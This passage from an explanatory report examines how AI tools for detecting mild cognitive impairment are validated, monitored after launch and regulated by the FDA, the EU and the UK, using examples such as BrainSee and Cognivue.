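Leaving out failed recordings can hide many missed patients. Suppose the software cannot score 30 of 150 impaired patients, because they spoke too quietly or the recording stopped early, and it flags 102 of the other 120. The developer could report a sensitivity of 85%, although the software flagged only 68% of all 150 impaired patients.

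What happens to the other 30 depends on the clinic. If it gives the MoCA to everyone whose recording fails, 132 of the 150 impaired patients (88%) go on to another test. Some healthy patients will also need the MoCA for the same reason. The protocol should therefore include a plan for failed recordings, and the results should cover all 150 impaired patients.

Patients who don't complete a test are unlikely to be a random group. In Thompson's pilot, 22 of 28 people completed the online test on time, slightly below the target of 80%, even though the team sent reminders. When asked to repeat it around the day of their appointment, only two-thirds did. People cited lack of time, technical trouble and, in three cases, forgetting. A clinic would be unwise to count patients who forget a memory test as healthy, although forgetting it doesn't prove they are impaired.

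In *CogniPaz, an Ecologically Oriented Gamified mHealth Tool for Detecting Mild Cognitive Impairment*, researchers studying a tablet test recorded malfunctions, lost data and how often participants needed help. The tablet saved results when the Wi-Fi failed and sent them later. However, the participants were at a hospital's cognitive disorders unit and always took the MoCA first, so they had just practised similar tasks and were perhaps tired when they started the tablet test. A family doctor using the tablet to decide who needs a MoCA would give the tablet test first.

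### How recent studies compare with these steps

Case-control studies, which recruit impaired and healthy people separately, are a quick way to build a tool, but they cannot measure the positive predictive value (PPV) it would have in an ordinary clinic.

*Development and classification accuracy of an automated cognitive screening tool* (2025) compared 53 cognitively normal people with 51 impaired ones. This looks like a case-control sample, since 49% impairment would be highly unusual among a family doctor's patients. Each person did a working-memory task (holding information in mind while using it), then four speaking tasks, then the memory task again to see whether practice helped. The best of the nine models tested used both rounds of the memory task and a personal story. Its AUC in cross-validation was 0.84, slightly better than that of a short paper test. Because the groups were small,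 the interval around that AUC is wide, from about 0.76 to 0.92, and picking the best of nine models probably inflated the result. The next step would be to test that model, unchanged, on new patients.

*Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia* (Zolnoori, 2026) sets out a case-control study of people receiving nursing at home in New York. By July 2025, the study had 55 patients with MCI or early dementia and 59 healthy ones. The tool will combine recordings of three ordinary nursing visits with the nurses' notes and a compulsory health assessment. Using ordinary visits is an advantage over asking people to describe a picture. The plan also includes checks of calibration and of errors by race, sex and age.

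The entry rules make the two groups easier to tell apart than impaired and healthy patients in general. The impaired group should have a CDR of 0.5 or 1 and a MoCA score of roughly 16 to 25, while the healthy group must have a CDR of 0 and a MoCA score of at least 26. Someone with a CDR of 0.5 and a MoCA score of 27 fits neither group, but a screening tool would still have to classify them. The study also excludes people who cannot speak to the nurse in English.

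The clinician who confirms each patient's group can consult the compulsory health assessment, which the tool also draws on. The tool's results may therefore match the clinician's partly because both use the same information. Testing the speech part alone would avoid this. Testing the tool on recordings made by nurses would also be useful, since in the study a research assistant attends the visit to operate the microphones.

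The largest of the recent results comes from a tablet test that combines movement, speech and augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to an on-screen view of the room. *Tablet-based augmented reality test spots mild cognitive impairment in under 15 minutes* (2026) reports that the test identified MCI with an AUC of 0.90 among 638 older adults in three countries, and did about as well in an independent validation. That is much higher than the New York speech tool's AUC of 0.73. Whether the result would hold in primary care depends on how the researchers recruited the participants and who decided which of them had MCI. If the researchers chose clear cases and very healthy volunteers, the spectrum effect could account for much of the difference between the two AUCs.

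A smaller study shows that such a test can perform poorly with a new group of patients. *Overcoming the diagnostic gap in mild cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease* (Poplawska-Domaszewicz, Streel and colleagues, 2026) tested Altoida's NeuroMarker, which uses the same three kinds of task, on 21 people with Parkinson's disease. The study left the algorithm unchanged, and the clinicians made their diagnoses without seeing its results. NeuroMarker flagged all six people whom the clinicians considered impaired, but also 11 of the other 15, a specificity of 27%.

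In the published data on individual patients, the four people the tool cleared were all men under 60 with degrees. The team used the short version of the diagnostic criteria, so the clinicians may have missed slight impairment in some of the 11. Others may have done badly on the test because Parkinson's disease affects movement. A fuller assessment of the 11 would have helped separate these explanations. Several of the researchers work for Altoida.

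Thompson and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary primary-care patients, and they sought a MoCA from everyone, not just people with low online scores. But their test had no established cut-off, so they looked for the best one in their own results. A cut-off of 24 gave a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 71%. That sensitivity could come from as few as 11 people with impairment, ten of them detected, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 98%. Even if both figures are accurate, the PPV would be about 36% at 15% prevalence. The team sensibly suggests using the test to decide whom to examine first in the clinic.

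### Does finding more patients help them?

An accurate tool can still do little good. In the verification example, the tool flagged 100 impaired patients and 200 healthy ones. If they refused follow-up as often as people did in the Task Force's screening trial, doctors would assess only 34 of the impaired patients, along with 68 of the healthy ones. If one in five of those 34 had a treatable cause, such as a sedative, about seven people would benefit from having it treated.

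A randomised trial can measure the overall effect of a tool by comparing clinics that use it with similar clinics that do not. Randomising clinics is usually better than randomising patients, because a doctor who sees flags for some patients may start to look harder for impairment in all of them.

A trial comparing the tool with usual care has to be large. If 1% of older patients receive a new diagnosis of MCI in a year of usual care, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, they need about 2,300 patients in each arm. If each clinic contributes 100 patients and the correlation between patients at the same clinic is 0.01, they need twice as many, about 4,600 patients from 46 clinics in each arm.

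New diagnoses are hard to interpret because some of the extra ones would be in people whose cognition would have returned to normal anyway. Specialists who do not know which trial arm a patient is in should check a sample of the diagnoses. The trial should also record referrals, treatable causes found, changes in treatment and waiting times at memory clinics.

Possible harms include anxiety, needless scans and false reassurance. The Task Force's trial found no rise in anxiety, but it did not test software that listens to consultations. To detect false reassurance, researchers could also run the tool in the comparison clinics without showing doctors the results, then follow impaired patients who scored below the cut-off in both groups of clinics. If doctors who see the negative results diagnose these patients later than doctors who don't, the tool is probably causing the delay.

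Thompson's team report that several participants had further evaluation and that some had potentially treatable contributing conditions. This is encouraging, but without a comparison group there is no way to tell how many of these cases doctors would have found at the same check-up without the tool.

Some randomised studies randomise only the order in which people take two tests, so that practice from the first test doesn't consistently favour the other. These studies measure how well the tests agree, not whether using them benefits patients.

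### Checks after launch

Once doctors use a tool, they rarely learn the true diagnosis of the patients it does not flag. A clinic can still track several things every month:

- the share of patients flagged, and the spread of scores
- the share of recordings or scans that fail, by age and language
- background noise, recording length and equipment
- how many flagged patients have the next assessment, and how many of those are impaired

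These figures will vary by chance, so the clinic should decide beforehand what counts as a warning. If the tool normally flags 30% of patients and the clinic sees 200 a month, a monthly rate between about 20% and 40% could be due to chance. A rate outside that range is worth investigating.

A tool can become less accurate while its flag rate stays the same. In the verification example, it flagged 300 of 1,000 patients, 100 of them impaired. If a new microphone made it flag 60 impaired patients and 240 healthy ones, the flag rate would still be 30%, but sensitivity would drop from 67% to 40%. The PPV would fall from 33% to 20%, which the clinic might notice if enough flagged patients had the next assessment. However, PPV can also fall because fewer patients are impaired.

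Clinics have to keep assessing a random sample of unflagged patients to measure directly how many impaired patients the tool misses. In the example, 7% of unflagged patients are impaired, so clinics that assess 200 of them a year should find about 14 who are impaired. If the share doubled, they would find about 28, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. A single practice may not manage 200 assessments, but a group of practices with the same software and equipment could share the work.

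Medical records are a poor substitute for assessing patients directly. Doctors record only a small fraction of MCI cases, and they look more closely at patients whom the tool flags, which introduces verification bias. A patient diagnosed two years after a negative result may also have become impaired after the test, rather than been missed by it.

A tool needs a new check after a software update, even if the classifier has not changed, because new transcription software alone can change the results. The developer can start by running the old and new versions on the recordings from the validation study, which already have a reference diagnosis. Comparing only the number of people flagged is not enough, because both versions might flag 300 of 1,000 people yet disagree about 120 of them. The developer should also count how many impaired people each version misses, and avoid tuning the new version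 to these recordings.

Because old recordings cannot test a new microphone, the clinic needs to record the same patients on both devices at once. For a new scanner, it needs to scan some people twice. If more than a pre-agreed share of patients cross the cut-off in either direction, the developer should repeat the silent run with new reference assessments. The developer should also do this when a clinic starts to use the tool for patients unlike those in the original study, such as speakers of another language.

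## What do regulators and reporting standards require?

In the United States, the rules depend heavily on what a developer claims the tool can do. A computerised test marketed as an aid to assessing cognition can often go on sale without a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Software marketed as able to identify or predict a disease usually needs a review. The two FDA rules most relevant to these tools set no minimum accuracy. European law requires outside review for more of these tools, but the public sees less of the evidence.

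### How the FDA classifies cognitive tests

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and puts computerised cognitive tests in the middle one, class II, under 21 CFR 882.1470. eCFR's *Computerized cognitive assessment aid* gives the wording in force in July 2026. The rule covers prescription devices that interpret a person's scores on a set of cognitive tasks. Such a device may describe how well someone is thinking now, but it may not identify a diagnosis, and its label must warn doctors of that.

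The FDA has exempted most of these devices from review before sale since it amended the rule in December 2019. The exemption does not cover a device that is meant for diagnostic assessment of a specific disease and relies on visual cues, auditory cues or use of the hand. A device also loses the exemption if its developer gives it a new intended use or a fundamentally different technology.

Exempt devices must still meet the class's "special controls". The developer has to document and test the software, and summarise any performance testing on the label. That summary must include sensitivity, specificity, PPV, NPV and the origin of the cut-offs, but only "if available". A developer who has never measured sensitivity in primary care can therefore leave it out.

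Some speech tools fit this rule better than others. The ki:elements test, which uses a word list and animal naming, is clearly a set of cognitive tasks. The New York tool analyzes speech from an ordinary appointment and sets no task, so it seems to fall outside the definition. Selling it to detect MCI would also mean claiming to identify a condition. Its developers would probably have to ask the FDA to create a new class.

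### Clearance and De Novo review

For 510(k) clearance, the developer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, with the same intended use and no new kinds of safety question. De Novo review is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no suitable comparison. The FDA weighs the device's own benefits and risks and, if it grants the request, creates a new classification with its own controls. Later developers can then use that device as their comparison.

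The cognitive-test class began this way in June 2015 with a device called Cognivue. FDA's *Medical Devices; Neurological Devices; Classification of the Computerized Cognitive Assessment Aid* required any firm that later sought clearance for such a test to meet the same special controls. Cambridge Cognition did so with a memory test called CANTAB Mobile.

The consultancy Innolitics republishes the FDA's public files on these products. The table draws on Innolitics' *BrainSee*, Innolitics' *COGNIVUE* and Innolitics' *Cantab Mobile*.

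| | BrainSee | Cognivue | CANTAB Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | De Novo, January 2024 | De Novo, June 2015 | Clearance, January 2017 |
| Intended use | Help predict whether amnestic MCI will progress to Alzheimer's dementia within five years | Help evaluate perception and memory | Help assess memory |
| Ages | 55 to 95 | 55 to 95 | 50 to 90 |
| People tested | 198 patients from 27 hospitals | 401 people from 13 communities for older adults | Not given |
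| Compared with | Clinicians' diagnoses over five years | A paper test | Not given |
| Result | Sensitivity 73%, specificity 96% | Agreement on 56% of impaired people and 95% of the rest | Not given |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Calibration | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The CANTAB Mobile file contains only the FDA's letter and a statement of intended use. The company may well have submitted accuracy data, but a doctor could not find them there.

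### BrainSee

BrainSee combines brain volumes from an MRI scan with age, sex, the MMSE and a detailed version of the CDR to produce a score from 0 to 100. A score above 50 means the patient looks more like people whose MCI progressed. It is not a screening tool. The FDA's summary states that doctors should not use it to diagnose amnestic MCI, so a patient needs that diagnosis first.

In the validation study, the software flagged 86 of the 118 patients who developed Alzheimer's dementia and three of the 80 who did not. The PPV was 97%, but 60% of the study's patients progressed, whereas only about 28% of people with MCI in Hisayama had dementia after five years. At the Hisayama rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 88%. The specificity is also uncertain, because it comes from only 80 people. If it were 92%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the PPV at that rate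 would be about 78%.

Missing patients probably helped raise the 60% figure. The researchers excluded another 209 eligible people whose outcome was undefined, mostly because they had not completed five years of follow-up. A patient who develops dementia in the second year has a known outcome straight away, but a patient who stays stable must remain in the study for all five years to be counted. Suppose 40 of 100 patients would progress, at an even rate over the five years, and half of all patients leave after three years. The study would count 32 of the 40 who progress but only 30 of the 60 who don't, so the rate would appear to be 52% instead of 40%.

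The study defined non-progressors as people who still had amnestic MCI after five years. The summary does not explain what happened to patients who returned to normal cognition, a common outcome in Hisayama. It also does not report how well age, sex and the two cognitive tests would have predicted progression without the scan, so readers cannot tell what the MRI adds.

About 90% of the patients were White. Only three Black patients progressed, and even if BrainSee flagged all three, its true sensitivity in Black patients could be as low as 44%. The summary gives no figures for education. The FDA acknowledged the lack of diversity and required a study after launch that includes ethnic minorities, people with less education, people with other illnesses and patients from community clinics. According to the company's statement in BioSpace's *Darmiyan Receives FDA Approval for Post Market Surveillance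 Study of BrainSee*, the FDA has approved the study plan. If the study follows newly enrolled patients for five years, it cannot finish before 2029.

### Cognivue

Cognivue is a ten-minute test in which people turn a handle to follow or pick out shapes, letters and words on a screen. The developer compared it with the SLUMS, a paper test scored from 0 to 30 like the MoCA. The summary reports "agreement" between the two tests instead of sensitivity and specificity. These are the results:

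| Cognivue result | SLUMS impaired | SLUMS mildly impaired | SLUMS unimpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 60 | 14 | 2 |
| Intermediate | 34 | 46 | 8 |
| Unimpaired | 13 | 114 | 110 |

The middle column is the relevant one for MCI. Of 174 people whom the SLUMS classed as mildly impaired, Cognivue rated 114, or 66%, as unimpaired. The headline agreement of 95% includes these 114 as agreements because it groups mildly impaired people with the unimpaired. The FDA's summary attributes the disagreement to people who scored 26 on the SLUMS, one point below normal, but does not state how many of the 114 had that score.

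The developer did well to set the cut-offs on a separate group of 92 people and to have the staff who gave the two tests work independently. It also retested 358 people on Cognivue a week or more later, and 42 of the 47 who had been rated impaired were rated impaired again.

The study left out people who made more than four errors when reading part of the consent form aloud. This rule could exclude both impaired people and healthy people who read poorly. The label warns that Cognivue's safety and effectiveness have not been established in people with less than 12 years of education.

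### Has the FDA authorised a speech classifier for MCI?

The public records show no AI screening tool for mild cognitive impairment (MCI) in either the FDA class for computerized cognitive assessment aids or the class for predicting progression from MCI. Innolitics' *Computerized Cognitive Assessment Aid* lists three reviewed devices in the first class: Cognivue, CANTAB Mobile and a test battery for the military. In June 2026 the FDA database listed BrainSee as the only device in the second class.

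A speech tool could still be on sale in the United States without appearing in these records, because exempt devices do not go through FDA review. The agency's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, also leaves out authorised devices until FDA has published their summaries. A doctor offered such a tool should ask the company for the tool's FDA decision number or, if there is none, why it is exempt.

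### What the FDA's AI guidance asks for

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what developers of AI devices should submit for review. It is not binding. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the coming year, as Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported. The draft asks for much of what a good validation study would provide anyway:

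- Test data should generally come from sites that played no part in building the tool. At least three geographically varied US sites may be appropriate.
- The developer should fix the analysis in advance, and whoever makes the reference diagnosis should not see the tool's result.
- Results should include confidence intervals, and the lower limit, not just the estimate, should meet the target.
- If the software rejects poor recordings or scans, the developer should recalculate accuracy as if the tool had got all of them wrong.
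- For a continuous risk score, suitable methods include calibration plots and decision curves.

BrainSee would have failed the third of these tests. Its sensitivity target was above 70%, but the confidence interval ran from 65% to 81%. The FDA accepted this because patients the software misses already have an MCI diagnosis and will probably stay under observation. That reasoning would not work for a screening tool, since a missed patient may have no follow-up.

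Under the draft, developers should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, site and equipment. A group needs to be large enough for firm conclusions only if the developer makes a claim about it. Schooling and language are not on the list for the analysis plan, although "other relevant confounding factors" could cover them. They may matter more for a speech tool than any of the listed factors.

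The FDA generally does not ask for a plan to monitor a device after launch as part of a clearance application unless the device's class requires one. In De Novo review, it can require monitoring for a whole class of devices, as it did for software like BrainSee.

The FDA's final guidance on planned updates is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A developer can describe future changes in the original application, along with the methods for making and testing them and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA agrees, the developer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a company that makes a speech-based screening tool and expects to replace its transcription software could commit to retesting the tool on the validation recordings and keeping the old version if sensitivity falls by more than a set amount. Developers of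 exempt devices don't submit an application, so they can't use this process.

### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation is one of two laws that apply in Europe. It has been in force for new devices since May 2021 and puts most software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher. The developer of a tool in these classes must satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to check devices. The developer must also supply clinical evidence that the tool performs as claimed, and keep collecting it after launch. Europe has no exemption like the American one for these tools. But the regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class, so European doctors may have nothing like the BrainSee file to read.

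The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these duties include managing risks, using high-quality data, keeping logs and documentation, giving users clear information and providing human oversight. The duty on data quality is the most relevant to the problems of research cohorts, because developers must consider whether their data suit the people and places the tool is meant for.

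These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply in August 2027, but the EU amended the Act in 2026. Parliament approved the changes in June to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval at the end of that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The Commission originally proposed delaying the duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

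### The United Kingdom

After Brexit, Great Britain kept rules based on older EU directives, which let developers of many low-risk software tools declare for themselves that they comply. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has been working on reforms that would require outside review of more software. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents.

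The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on what is worth using, but it cannot license or ban a device. Its evidence standards for digital products, which it extended to AI in 2022, are guidance for developers and buyers. Under NICE's dementia guideline, doctors should not rule out dementia just because someone has a normal score on a cognitive test. They should be at least as cautious about a low-risk score from speech software.

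### Verification, analytical validation and clinical validation

Developers of digital measures often sort their evidence using V3, a framework from the non-profit Digital Medicine Society. In 2022, Johannes Tröger and colleagues at ki:elements used it to evaluate the company's speech score in Dutch memory-clinic patients and a small group of healthy people in Scotland.

1. Verification checks that the software measures what it is supposed to measure in the recording. The team tested whether the automatic system could reliably extract the score in both languages.
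2. Analytical validation checks that the measurement reflects the ability in question. The team compared the score with the MMSE.
3. Clinical validation checks that the score means something for patients. The team compared people with memory complaints, MCI and dementia, and tested whether the score followed decline over time.

A tool can pass one stage and fail the next. Software might count pauses perfectly, and pause counts might correlate with MMSE scores, yet the tool's score could still miss most people with MCI. Even the third stage does not require the developer to test a fixed cut-off on primary care patients, so passing it does not establish how accurate the score is in primary care.

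Under this framework, the evidence for two other products is closer to analytical than to clinical validation. Cognivue's main result is agreement with a paper test, and the New York speech tool predicts a low MoCA score.

### TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and PROBAST+AI

These three research standards are not legally binding. Journals can require them, but a regulator can authorise a tool whose developers followed none of them.

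TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers on developing or testing a prediction model. Under the checklist, authors should report where the data came from, how they chose the sample size, how they handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including its calibration and any differences between groups. They should also state whether other researchers can get the data and code.

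STARD-AI (2025) is a 40-item reporting checklist for studies that measure the accuracy of an AI test against a reference standard. Authors should report how they recruited patients, which version of the software they used, how they set the cut-off and what happened to everyone who enrolled. The preprint on the New York tool leaves out which patients the team used to set the tool's cut-offs.

PROBAST+AI (2025) is for people who review such studies. They answer questions about the participants and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis, then judge how far bias could have distorted the results and whether the study applies to the patients they care about. A speech study with half its volunteers impaired could report every item on both checklists and still be rated poorly on PROBAST+AI, because its volunteers differ from ordinary patients.

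The standards do have some influence on regulators. The FDA's draft guidance cites the original PROBAST in its discussion of data leakage.

### More evidence first, or monitored early use?

This dispute is unresolved. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 conflicting comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) describes submissions from patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers. Most tools for detecting MCI only produce a score, so the FDA's questions do not directly cover them, but the same choice arises for them.

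The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly judged framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber supports basing evidence requirements on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the 2026 changes only provided more time.

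There is a reasonable case for early use of MCI tools in particular, because doctors now miss most MCI and a flag that leads to a ten-minute paper test does little direct harm. Measuring sensitivity well takes a study of over a thousand patients, which a small company may be unable to afford before it has any sales. No study before launch can cover every clinic, microphone and accent.

The argument for waiting is that a tool will miss some patients, and ordinary complaints and incident reports will rarely reveal them. A screening tool looks safe on the Chamber's first measure because a doctor acts on each flag. But when the tool doesn't flag a patient, the decision in effect rests on the software alone. Monitoring the tool in use will therefore do little to find missed patients unless someone pays to assess a random sample of those it didn't flag.

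Under the compromise, doctors have been able to use BrainSee since January 2024, although the evidence on Black patients, people with less schooling and community clinics is still to come. That may be tolerable for patients already under a specialist's care. But a screening tool's sensitivity in ordinary patients should be measured before the tool is sold, since a silent run can do this safely. Precise figures for smaller groups could follow, as long as the label names the untested groups and the regulator sets a deadline.
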